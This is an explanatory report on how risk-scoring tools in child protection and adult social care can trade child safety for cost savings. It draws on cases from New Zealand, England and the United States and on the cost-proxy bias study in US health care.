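# Conflicts between protection and cost control in risk-scoring systems for social care and child welfare

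## What these systems decide and why their two goals can conflict

Agencies that protect children or arrange care for adults usually have more cases than they have the staff, places or money to handle, and many use risk scores to sort them. A risk score is a number that ranks or estimates how likely a person is to have a defined outcome, such as a child entering foster care. Some scores come from machine-learning models fitted to thousands of old case records, and others from forms on which a worker ticks boxes and adds up points. Both count as algorithms here because they use a fixed rule to turn facts about a person into a number or category, which the agency then acts on.

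Agencies have two legitimate goals when they use a risk-scoring tool. The protective goal is to keep a child or adult from serious harm, including harm from needless intervention. The budget goal is to limit or reduce spending or caseload. A single technical setting can determine how much of one goal the agency gives up for the other. When a system makes that trade-off without anyone having stated or approved it, the result is a hidden objective conflict, even if nobody meant to conceal it.

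### Three decisions

The best-studied decision is whether to investigate a report about a child. In the United States, call screeners at child protection hotlines make this decision. They either "screen in" a referral, which normally opens an investigation, or screen it out. US agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026).

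Agencies also decide which families to offer preventive help, such as nurse visits or a parenting programme. Families can generally refuse it. A score used here may rank families by risk, but *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes the riskiest cases from the most responsive ones, where intervention would make the most difference. A family can be at very high risk and still gain little from the programme on offer.

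The third decision is how much care to fund for an older or disabled adult. An assessor records whether the person can wash, dress, eat and remember to take medicine, and a formula converts the answers into weekly hours, a budget or a funding band. The formula may not predict anything. The budget goal is more obvious here because an agency that lowers the hours for each band cuts spending on everyone in it, even though their needs have not changed.

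### One referral, from phone call to action

In a hypothetical case, a teacher phones a county hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry, in the same clothes, for two weeks. The call screener enters the family's names, and the software gathers the county's existing records, which are an earlier report about an older sister, the mother's time in drug treatment, and the family's benefit history. It returns a risk score of 68 out of 100.

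The developers built the model from several years of old referrals. They trained it to predict whether a court would remove the child from home within two years. Removal is therefore the training target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It is also a proxy, meaning that it stands in for maltreatment, which nobody can observe directly. The proxy is imperfect because courts remove some children who would have been safe at home, and other children suffer for years without any court hearing of them.

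The county has set its threshold, the score at which a different action begins, at 75 because about sixty referrals a week score that high and its investigators can take on about sixty new cases a week. This is a capacity threshold, which is set so that the number of people selected fits the places or staff available. With more investigators, the county might set the threshold at 65, and the boy would be above it with the same score he has now.

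The default decision is what happens to a case at a given score unless a member of staff changes it. At a score of 68, the default is to screen the call out and post the mother a list of food banks. The screener remembers that the teacher mentioned a bruise. She can ask her supervisor for an override, which is a decision by authorised staff to depart from the system's result, but she may not ask if the afternoon is busy.

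Caseworkers do not simply follow risk scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzes verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they cited the algorithm's heavy reliance on historical data and its lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. How much a threshold affects families therefore depends a good deal on the default decision and how much effort it takes to override it.

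Suppose the supervisor lets the default stand and an adult in the home breaks the boy's arm in March. The boy is then a missed case, or false negative, meaning a person who scored below the threshold and was later harmed. Now suppose the county investigates another family, which scored 82, although the children would have been safe without an investigation. That is a needless intervention, or false positive. The county seldom learns for certain which investigations were needless, because an investigation may change what happens next.

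Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Results from an early New Zealand model show how large this trade-off can be. The model, described in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013), scored 57,986 young children whose families received welfare benefits. It was trained to predict substantiated maltreatment by age five, meaning that a social worker had investigated and found clear evidence. The model produced a new score whenever a family's benefit situation changed, so the riskiest tenth of scores covers fewer than a tenth of the children.

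| Scores selected | Share of children on benefits selected | Share of later substantiated children selected | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 6.9% | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Riskiest 20% | 15.9% | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Riskiest 30% | 26.1% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Riskiest 50% | 46.5% | 79.3% | 20.7% |

Even in the riskiest tenth, social workers substantiated maltreatment by age five for only 47.8% of the children. An agency that picks a row from this table as its threshold is deciding how many needless interventions it will accept to avoid one missed case. A short formula can recover this implied trade-off from the threshold, even if the agency never wrote it down.

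### Where the goals agree and where they part

The two goals often favour the same decision. Suppose the hungry boy has a 40% chance of entering foster care, which would cost the county $60,000, and a $9,500 home-visiting programme would halve that chance. The programme would save $12,000 in expected placement costs, more than its price, and make the boy more likely to grow up safely at home.

The New Zealand researchers made a related argument using figures from a nurse home-visiting programme, which had cut substantiated maltreatment by 46% in an earlier evaluation and cost about $9,500 per family. Of 100 children in the highest-risk tenth, about 48 would have a substantiated case without the programme. Providing it to all 100 would cost $950,000 and prevent about 22 of those cases, at roughly $43,000 each. Vaithianathan and colleagues put the cost at $41,000 per avoided maltreatment, against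 $157,000 if every child on benefits received the programme. The calculation assumes that the programme reduces risk by the same proportion in every family, which nobody had shown. If it does, targeting by risk prevents nearly four times as much maltreatment for the same money. The researchers also said openly that they expected costly services to have a "budgetary threshold", and proposed that a child's risk should determine which side of it the child fell on.

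Suppose a nine-year-old girl has severe disabilities, and her exhausted father has twice left her without medication. Her risk of serious harm is high. Nursing and respite care at home would cost $45,000 a year until she is grown. Without that support, she would probably stay where she is and suffer, and the county would never pay for a placement, because no foster home can take her. Protecting her would mean providing the support, but doing so would not save the county any money. A tool that ranked families by how much public money an intervention would save would therefore put her near the bottom.

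A similar argument arose over welfare benefits in New Zealand, where the Ministry of Social Development estimated the future cost to government of everyone on a benefit and used reductions in that "future welfare liability" to set priorities. Rosenberg (2015), in *The 'Investment Approach' is Not an Investment Approach*, objected that the measure included only costs to government, so it improved in the same way whether a person left benefits for a good job or for homelessness. Rosenberg was an economist for the country's trade union federation, but the state's own Productivity Commission had given a similar warning, noting that early deaths from obesity would lower the liability. The commission also defended the measure within limits. In employment services, it expected lower liability to track outcomes people value, because those services exist to get clients into work.

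That defence gets weaker as the service moves from employment towards care or protection, where the person most in need may never become cheap to support. In *Social Investment (in Wellbeing?)*, Hughes (2022), writing as an adviser at the New Zealand Treasury, partly accepted both positions. He argued that large early spending on the most disadvantaged children may pay for itself even in narrowly fiscal terms, but that an agency that considers only fiscal returns will undervalue what it buys.

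### Why a high threshold proves little by itself

A high threshold reduces the number of cases an agency must pay for, but it also spares families an investigation, so it is not necessarily a sign of cost-cutting. In an investigation, strangers question a child, look through the home and may contact the school and the doctor, while the parents wait to learn whether they will lose their children. The investigation also leaves a record, and models of this type use records to predict risk. The New Zealand model, for example, included earlier child protection reports about other children in the family among its predictors. Vaithianathan (2014), in a conference abstract, described the two possible errors as overlooking signs that children are unsafe and over-reacting when they are safe.

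An estimated 37.4% of American children, and 53% of Black children, go through a child protection investigation before they turn eighteen, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025). In fiscal year 2023, about 3.08 million children were the subject of an agency response, and agencies found 546,159 of them, roughly 18%, to be victims of maltreatment, according to the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA, 2025). Some of the other 82% were maltreated but the worker could not establish it, and some of the families got help they wanted, so the 82% is not a count of needless interventions.

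*Sibyl* (2021), a study with call screeners in a Colorado county, notes that missed cases mean prolonged suffering and sometimes death. The level of a threshold therefore doesn't show which goal an agency was pursuing. The reasons for setting it there are better evidence. If managers compared missed cases and needless interventions at several thresholds before choosing one, they were at least weighing protection. If the threshold rises whenever investigators resign, the agency is setting it according to staff capacity.

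### Concealed, unnoticed and unresolved conflicts

Officials conceal a conflict when they know that the system trades protection for savings but present the trade as something else. An agency would do this if it raised a threshold to meet a budget cut but told the public that new research had identified a safer one. Proving concealment requires evidence of what officials knew.

The two goals can conflict without anyone intending or noticing it. For example, developers might choose foster placement as the training target because the records are complete. If courts placed fewer children in years when the county was short of foster homes, a model trained on those years would learn to rate similar families as low-risk. The risk score would then partly reflect the shortage of foster homes, and the developers might not realize it.

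Some conflicts persist even though everyone involved can see them. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months of fieldwork at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, including observation of 55 meetings and interviews with 20 people. Staff there used CANS, a questionnaire that scores a foster child's mental health needs. The state also used the score to calculate foster parents' pay, which was reasonable because a child with greater needs costs more to look after. But a foster parent who helped a child recover could lose income at the next six-monthly assessment. Caseworkers raised scores to keep the pay up and the placement intact, which made the scores less useful as a guide to the child's mental health. Most of those interviewed knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool". They complained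 about it openly but kept using it because state law required it.

Virginia's case is more public but less certain. The state opened in-home services for 31% of high-risk child protection referrals in 2025, up from 23% in 2024, according to All Virginia News' *In-home services cases opened for 31% of high-risk CPS referrals* (2026). In both years, the department acknowledged that only a small portion of high-risk cases received these services and said, in identical words, that it was reviewing ways to do better. Its published cards do not explain the gap or show whether the other families got help elsewhere, so money is only one possible cause.

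Better analysis may resolve a conflict that no one has noticed, but it helps little where staff already understand the problem and lack the authority to change the rule.

### From checklists to predictive models

Scoring in child welfare predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examines 50 publications on American systems and describes a computer program for placement decisions from as early as 1986. Statistical risk models became more common after 1995, when the federal government began to fund automated case records, and machine learning returned from about 2015. According to the review, several states had adopted such systems partly to reduce costs.

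In 2012, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development commissioned a study of risk modelling from the University of Auckland team that published the 2013 paper. The ministry's *Vulnerable children* states that the purpose was to direct "scarce" protective and preventive resources. The researchers had voluntary early help in mind, but they worried that if a family refused it, an agency that knew the family's score might feel obliged to watch them more closely.

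The same researchers then applied the method where families have less choice. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, invited proposals in 2014 and awarded the contract to a team that included all four researchers from the New Zealand paper. The county's call screeners began using the resulting score in August 2016. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A high score could contribute to an investigation, rather than lead to an offer of help as the New Zealand researchers had proposed, so a false positive was more serious for the family.

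Adoption by other American agencies has been uneven. Oregon introduced a statewide tool inspired by Allegheny's in 2018, while California abandoned its own proposal in 2019, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Many agencies dropped tools built by private companies because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). Of the 21 state and local agencies that met federal officials in December 2025, only those from California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties that used predictive models, StateScoop reported.

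The federal Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) notes that most agencies still use manual tools with preset questions and weights. These tools deserve the same scrutiny as those that use machine learning. Kentucky screens reports with a rule-based tool called Structured Decision Making. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, lists as a common criticism that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute. If that is right, the tool excludes some children whom the law covers.

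Federal policy now favours predictive systems. In May 2026, ACF announced $6 million for pilots that it expected to divert low-risk families from the system and flag high-risk cases for immediate attention (ACF, 2026). The announcement presents these aims as complementary and gives no rule for families near the cutoff between low and high risk.

Adult social care adopted scoring separately from child welfare. In the 2000s, English councils began using "resource allocation systems", which convert points on a questionnaire into an indicative personal budget. In 2016, Arkansas stopped leaving disabled people's home-care hours to nurses' discretion and began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups. Australia has since adopted a scored assessment for aged care. These assessments help determine how many hours of help people receive with tasks such as getting out of bed.

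## Finding out what the system was asked to achieve

The people who propose a scoring system and those who agree to pay for it have to give reasons. Officials usually write those reasons down before staff see any scores, so an audit can start with the documents and examine the model afterwards.

The auditor collects the business case, tender, contract, budget papers, impact assessments and evaluation plan, then copies out every goal, with its date and any figure attached. The exact wording matters because goals tend to change as officials restate them in later documents.

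| Document | Main readers | What it tends to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Senior managers, finance officers | Forecast savings, posts to leave vacant, the expected cost of doing nothing |
| Tender | Possible suppliers | The problem the agency wants solved and the number of cases it expects |
| Contract | The agency and the supplier | What triggers payment and what the supplier may keep secret |
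| Budget papers | Ministers or councillors | Savings that the agency has already taken out of next year's budget |
| Impact assessment | Privacy and ethics reviewers | The harms officials foresaw and their reason for using the data |
| Evaluation plan | Funders, researchers | The results that will count as success |

Budget papers deserve particular attention. If an agency has already deducted the savings, its managers must reduce spending whether or not the tool works.

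### Spotting a goal that the public never saw

Suppose the county in the hungry boy's case describes its score online as a way to find children in danger. In the business case, managers add that the score will let them leave six investigator posts vacant and save $540,000 a year. Under the contract, the county withholds a tenth of the supplier's fee until investigations fall by 8%. The website mentions neither the savings nor the planned fall in investigations. Managers are more likely to act on goals like these, which have numbers and in one case a penalty, than on a general commitment to safety.

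Budget goals often appear under softer names, such as "demand management", "efficiency" or "better targeting of resources". The last phrase can mean either that the same staff will protect more children or that fewer staff will handle the same caseload. *Recognize*, a Center for Safe and Stable Futures handout on the North Carolina legislature's website, credits predictive models with fewer deaths and near-deaths and mentions "resource allocation", but gives no sums of money. In a longer report for the same advocacy group, also titled *Recognize*, Brodsky (2026) makes the meaning clearer by calling on agencies to direct limited staff time to the children at greatest risk.

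Financial language doesn't always indicate a savings goal. In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the federal agency ACF lists "fiscal stewardship" among the priorities that its pilots support. It defines the term as obeying the rules on federal money, keeping internal controls and preventing waste and fraud, so an auditor would be wrong to record it as a plan to cut services.

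A difference between two documents does not prove concealment either. A web page is short, and an official may put a savings figure in a business case only because the finance form has a box for one. An auditor can check whether anyone later held the service to that figure.

### Where a budget goal enters the system

A risk-scoring system can build in a budget goal through what it predicts. If a model estimates how much a person will cost the state, a high score means a high expected cost. Staff who start with the highest scores are then working to save money, even if they believe they are prioritising the people in greatest need. The system's documents usually show what the model predicts, so a reviewer can often identify this goal without examining the model itself.

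Cost control can also enter through a capacity threshold, which limits the number of cases flagged to what staff can handle. The budget decision is then how many staff the agency hires, which can be seen in staffing plans and the case volumes in a tender. ACF requires applicants for its pilots to explain how they will set and evaluate risk thresholds, and to address opportunities for staff to override the score, so the successful applications are worth requesting.

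The budget goal may instead be built into how success is measured or how payment is set. Even if neither the model nor the threshold includes costs, staff and suppliers learn which results bring praise or income and adjust their work accordingly. To promote a tool for pricing children's care placements, the British public-sector consultancy iESE reports that one council saved £307,000 on eight cases in four months. That figure doesn't show what happened to the eight children, which a buyer would also need to know.

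### New Zealand's investment approach

New Zealand's "future welfare liability" was a prediction of cost. In 2011 the government borrowed the method from the state accident insurer, which estimates what its current claimants will cost in future. Actuaries used two decades of benefit records to project how long each person on welfare would stay there. They then added up the expected payments, giving less weight to those further away:

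Liability = the sum, over each future year *t*, of expected cost in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future dollar counts for less than a present one. At 3%, if the actuaries expect a teenager to draw $12,000 a year for ten years, the liability is about $102,000. If they expect a worker to draw the same amount for one year, the liability is just under $12,000.

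Rosenberg, the trade union economist, gave the example of a skilled printer who loses her job as newspapers decline. She would find work eventually, but probably at lower pay. Suppose $5,000 of retraining would get her a much better job without shortening her time on a benefit. Her liability would stay the same, so the ministry would record a cost of $5,000 and no gain. Rosenberg also cited ministry staff who described moving money from short-term jobseekers to people with higher liabilities, such as sole parents.

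The liability figure gave the ministry little information about how people fared. Rosenberg obtained data showing that in 2014 the ministry recorded only 45.6% of benefit cancellations as "obtained work". He estimated that between 29.2% and 43.8% of those who left benefits were in neither work nor full-time study. Some had found a supportive partner and others had gone to prison.

Jenesa Jeram defended the policy in a newspaper column reproduced in Kiwiblog's *Why the Government should track future liabilities* (2017). She argued that measuring liability was useful mainly because it showed officials which circumstances led to long spells on welfare, rather than as a way to cut costs. This is a good argument for using liability to find people who need help, but the ministry also used the figure to judge whether the help worked, which the argument does not justify.

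The problem with that became clear when the government raised benefits for poor families with children. According to the NZ Herald, the actuaries estimated that better management had cut the liability by $1.7 billion in 2015–16, while a package to relieve child hardship had added $1.5 billion. The writer added that the savings had arguably made the package possible, which is a fair point in favour of controlling costs, but the package still counted as a loss that cancelled out most of the year's savings.

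### The dispute over children

The same ministry was developing the maltreatment score it had commissioned in 2012. Its officials published an unusually full record, including a feasibility study, two ethical reviews and a privacy assessment. The most contentious proposal was to test the model in a two-year observational study. The minister, Anne Tolley, received this proposal in a briefing paper in 2014, according to ANZSOG's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a teaching case for public managers.

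RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reported that officials wanted to score all 60,000 children born in a year and then see whether the predictions came true. The Children's Commissioner doubted that any ethics committee would have approved the study. VINE's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* quotes Tolley's rejection of the plan: "Not on my watch! These are children not lab rats". In *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, the Ministry of Social Development replied that child protection workers and police would have acted on reports as usual and that every child would have received the normal support. The ministry abandoned the study and confined further work to old, anonymised cases.

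Critics of this plan objected to watching children whom the state had marked as high risk, whether or not the score served a budget goal. Cost came into children's policy through a different document, the Modernising Child, Youth and Family Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2016). The panel, which the government had asked to redesign the child protection system, proposed an investment approach built on "forward liability", meaning a child's cumulative costs across a lifetime. It recommended an indicative target of halving the total over a generation, with a 20% cut in the first five years. For Māori children, who made up an estimated six in ten of those likely to experience vulnerability, it proposed a cut of 25–30% within five years.

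The panel wanted annual investment in the new department to rise from existing funding of $783 million to $1,307 million by 2019/20. Most of the increase would come from other agencies' budgets, where the panel also expected most of the eventual savings. It warned that capped funding could "drive adverse behaviour" in the use of money meant for the most vulnerable children.

Its advisers had anticipated several objections to the welfare measure. They proposed adding a financial value for outcomes that government accounts omit, such as early death, so that a child's death would not register as a saving. They also wanted an index of well-being and a separate measure of need alongside liability. Recording need separately from services matters because if an agency stops helping a child, its spending on that child falls, but the child's need is still on record.

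The weakness was in the targets, because the panel said that better lives would be the indicator of success but applied its headline percentages to liability. A manager could meet such a target by improving children's lives or, for a few years, by providing less, and only the other two measures would show which had happened. An auditor should check whether the department ever built those two measures and gave them the same standing as the liability target. *Lifetime Wellbeing Model for New Zealand Children*, by Deutschle and Browne, later presented a joint model from the children's ministry and the consultancy EY.

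Social investment lost prominence under the Labour-led government, which renamed the agency in charge the Social Wellbeing Agency. The coalition that took office in 2023 revived the approach. In the Cabinet paper *Accelerating Social Investment* (Public Service Commission, 2024), finance minister Nicola Willis proposed a new Social Investment Agency to review the more than $70 billion the government spends on social services each year. She wrote that the approach might bring long-term fiscal benefits, but that measuring improvements in people's lives was "equally as important".

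That sets out two goals more clearly than the earlier policy did, but leaves open which should take priority when they conflict. The economist Arthur Grimes, quoted by RNZ (2024), raised the same objection to the original version as Rosenberg did. Joy, in *Social investment is back*, warned that a purely fiscal approach ignores the systemic causes of poverty.

Scoop reported that the government's 2025 budget gave social investment $275 million over four years, including a $190 million fund and $25 million for initiatives that help keep children and vulnerable adults out of state care. The Social Investment Agency was still running the fund in January 2026, according to its *Our Impact 2024-25* (2026). The NZ Herald has described plans for social investment bonds, intended to give the state a financial incentive to improve lives. The bonds' payment terms would be the first thing to read, because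 they would show whether investors earn money when a child is safer or when a child costs less.

### English councils and payment by results

In England, the budget goal entered these systems mainly through targets and payments. From 2012, the government's Troubled Families programme paid councils up to £4,000 for each family that met set results, such as better school attendance, less crime or a parent in work. Councils had to find eligible families and then prove that those families had improved, and both tasks required records from several agencies. Bristol City Council built a database that joined council, police and school records on tens of thousands of families, and its analysts later used it to model risks to children. The payments gave councils a financial reason to identify families who qualified and were likely to meet the targets, even if other families were in more danger.

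Other councils bought a system from a private company, Xantura. London Councils' *Venture Spotlight* described it as a way of "keeping children safer through the use of predictive analytics" and of targeting services and resources more effectively. Hackney, Southwark and Thurrock tried it with support from a programme run by London Councils and EY, according to CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System*.

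EY and Xantura addressed possible buyers in a different tone. Their undated sales presentation, EY and Xantura's *Building capacity through data and analytics to improve life outcomes*, opens its case with rising demand and shrinking budgets, then gives targets for each stage of a child's progress through the system:

| Stage | Target |
|---|---|
| Gathering information on a new referral | 30–50% less effort |
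| Referrals that staff screen and then close without action | 50% fewer |
| Cases moved from social care to early help | 125 |
| Cases on which staff reduce the level of intervention five months early | 20 |
| Cases prevented from reaching local authority care | 22 |

Some of these targets could serve both protection and cost control. A child who stays safely at home because help came in time is better off, and the council saves the cost of a placement. The target for reducing intervention early is harder to interpret. The 20 cases would otherwise have lasted about 18 months each, so ending that level of support five months early would free 100 months of casework, but each child would lose more than a quarter of their time with that support. EY and Xantura set no matching target for how many of those children should remain safe afterwards.

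Moving 125 cases to early help also assumes that early help is available. According to EY and Xantura's own figures, councils cut spending on early intervention by 40% between 2010/11 and 2015/16, and central funding for it was due to fall by another 29% by 2019/20. If a council moves a family from social care to a service with a waiting list, its social care caseload falls before the family gets any help from that service.

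In the presentation, EY and Xantura also blamed any failure to achieve forecast savings on services that did not make use of the tool. They recommended an "auditable benefit target", signed off by the steering group at the design stage, with "incentives for both parties" to reach it. This recommendation gives an auditor a document to request, the signed target, and identifies the steering group as its approver. It does not establish what any particular council agreed, and Hackney may have negotiated different terms.

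Hackney paid Xantura £361,400 over four years and then dropped the system because it had not delivered the expected benefits, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). Without knowing which benefits the council expected, an outsider cannot tell whether the system failed to protect children, failed to save money, or both. Hackney has continued to link prevention with savings. Hackney Council's *CED S451 Transformation Consultancy Support Prevention and Demand Management* (2025) records that its procurement board approved consultants to speed up work on "prevention and demand management" and identify significant financial savings, although that contract was not for a scoring system.

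Hackney's system is no longer running. The surest way to find out whether Southwark, Thurrock and Bristol still use theirs in 2026 is to ask each council, since English councils have no duty to list their scoring tools in a national register. The question needs careful wording, because a council may have switched off a predictive model but kept the combined database it used, or changed supplier and renamed the tool.

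### The American order of November 2025

President Trump's executive order *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the health secretary to expand states' use of predictive analytics and artificial intelligence to recruit and keep caregivers, match them with children, and direct federal child welfare money to its most effective uses. It does not mention scoring children for risk. The order separately requires an annual scorecard that covers deaths and injuries from abuse as well as "unnecessary entries into foster care".

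The goal had widened by the following spring. In its progress report on the order, ACF (2026) described a meeting with 20 states on using predictive risk modelling "to decrease the number of children entering foster care". ACF no longer included the word "unnecessary", but used it again two weeks later when it announced its pilot grants, so the omission may have been loose drafting. It still matters, because an agency can reduce entries by protecting children at home or by leaving them in danger, and only the first is the stated aim.

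ACF has also offered money for improving a related number, the ratio of foster homes to children in foster care. In May 2026, it announced $7 million in prizes for states with the highest or most improved ratio, including a top prize of $3 million (ACF, 2026). A state with 800 homes and 1,000 children has a ratio of 0.8. It can reach 1.0 by recruiting 200 homes or by having 200 fewer children in care, and the ratio does not measure whether those 200 children are safe. ACF does say that states should reduce entries into care "responsibly", and its scorecard could show injuries rising, but the prizes depend on the ratio.

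According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio and New Jersey, won pilot grants of about $600,000 each, and ACF plans to track their projects alongside data from its campaign to improve the ratio. Some of the projects will score hotline calls. An auditor in one of those states should find out whether managers judge the pilot by the ratio, by children's injuries, or by both.

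ACF described a South Carolina prevention project as intended both to prevent unnecessary foster care entries and to "maximize" claims for federal prevention money. Claiming more federal money is a budget goal, but it need not mean spending less on families. It may, however, lead the state to choose services that qualify for reimbursement over others that families need more.

### How outsiders get the papers

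Much of the material is already public, though scattered. Reporters at the Hackney Citizen found the payments to Xantura in the council's published spending records, listed as "consultancy fees" or "computer licences". The council was then refusing to release details of the system, according to the paper's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*. New Zealand publishes many of its budget documents, and The Treasury's *Social Investment Portfolio* (2024) includes the Cabinet paper that revived social investment and a guide to why officials withheld parts of the release.

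Outsiders can use freedom of information law to request the rest. A request works best when it names a document. A request for "everything about the algorithm" is likely to be refused on grounds of cost, while "the benefits target approved by the steering group, and the minutes of that meeting" is easy to find and hard to refuse. Footnotes are a good place to find the names of documents. The New Zealand panel cited an unpublished feasibility study by Ernst & Young, and a member of the public later filed a request for *Unpublished documents referenced in the Expert Panel Final Report*. Requests can also produce data, as Rosenberg's did, and in Australia they produced documents about the scoring of aged care.

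In Britain and New Zealand, an agency normally has 20 working days to answer an information request. It may withhold material that would damage a supplier's commercial interests, but the requester can ask for a redacted version and can appeal to an independent official. Even unhelpful answers can be revealing. In 2015 Hackney replied to one request that it did not tell families about the profiling because doing so could prejudice the process.

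Britain also has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe the tools they use, including each tool's purpose, its data and the role of staff. The government has required its departments to use it since 2024, but it is voluntary for councils, which run children's services and adult social care. Even a complete record may leave out what an auditor of the system's aims most needs. A council could accurately describe a tool's purpose as "helping staff identify children at risk" without publishing the savings target, the payment terms or the number of cases it can afford. The record helps an auditor learn that a tool exists and who owns it, but they still have to request the business case. Anyone can use these routes, unlike an individual's right to an explanation of a decision about them.

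### The claim that prevention serves both goals

Nearly all of these programmes rest on the same claim: help families early, and fewer children will suffer while the state spends less. It held for the hungry boy in the earlier example. Whether it holds for a given programme depends on four quantities:

Net saving per family = *p* × *e* × *C* − *S*

Here *p* is the chance that a child will enter care if the family gets no help, *e* is the proportion by which the service reduces that chance, *C* is the cost of care and *S* is the cost of the service. With the earlier figures of $60,000 for care and $9,500 for a home-visiting programme that halves the risk, the county breaks even when *p* is about 32%. Below that level, the programme still prevents harm but costs more than it saves. If the programme reduces risk by only 20%, the break-even point rises to 79%, and few families have a risk that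 high.

The effect of the service therefore needs better evidence than a supplier's forecast. In the first phase of the Troubled Families programme, councils reported success with almost every family and collected payment for it, but the official evaluation in 2016 found no consistent evidence that the programme had made a significant difference. Many families improve after a crisis even without help, and a scheme that pays for improvement will pay for those cases too. A 2019 evaluation of the second phase did find fewer children in care than in a comparison group, so the idea may work when the service is good enough.

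To accept the claim for a scoring system, an agency would need to compare families who received the service with similar families who did not, ideally chosen at random. It would need to measure harm in ways that its own decisions do not determine, such as hospital treatment for injuries, because managers can lower the number of children in care by changing the rules for removal. It would also have to follow the families whose cases staff diverted or closed early, since missed cases would appear among them. The accounts should include the cost of the service and any costs that moved to schools, hospitals or relatives.

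Even then, the savings may not be available to spend. A children's home with one empty bed still pays its night staff, and the New Zealand panel did not expect liability to begin falling until the third year. A council that has promised its finance department a saving within twelve months will probably have to find it elsewhere, and the quickest way is to raise the threshold for intervention.

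## Checking what the model was trained to predict

An agency that wants to predict harm to children needs records of past harm, but it has few. Most abuse and neglect happens at home, the victims are often too young to describe it, and the adults who know about it have reasons to keep quiet. The agency does have a full record of its own activity, including the calls it took, the families it investigated, the children it placed in care and the money it spent on them. Developers therefore tend to train models on what agencies did or spent. The model will rank families by whichever recorded outcome the developers picked, even though the business case may promise safer children.

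Saxena and colleagues reviewed 50 American publications, of which 28 concerned models of the risk of future maltreatment and 15 concerned recommendations about where to place a child. In the risk models, a "maltreatment event" has to be one that somebody reported and somebody else recorded.

Even records that look like plain observations contain the judgement of the person who filled in the form. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared caseworkers' scored risk forms with their written notes for about 2,000 cases in Washington State. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. How well the parents cooperated with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A parent who refuses to cooperate may be dangerous or only frightened, and a model trained on that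 rating will score both kinds of parent alike.

### Cost

A cost target measures what an agency or insurer paid for a person's care, so it misses any need that nobody met. It also rises and falls with the budget. If a county closes its day centre for people with dementia, it spends less on them, and a model retrained on the new records will give them lower scores even though they are as ill as before.

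The best-documented example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict what their care would cost the following year.

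Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' medical records, which outsiders seldom get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Those measurements strengthen the finding, because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor.

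Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm still looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same amount, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median.

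The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%, which shows the size of the gap. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same records by the same method, changing only the target, and looked at the top 3% of patients in each ranking. None of these models closed the gap completely.

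| Training target | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group, and that group still accounted for much of the future spending. Doctors' discretion raised the Black share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

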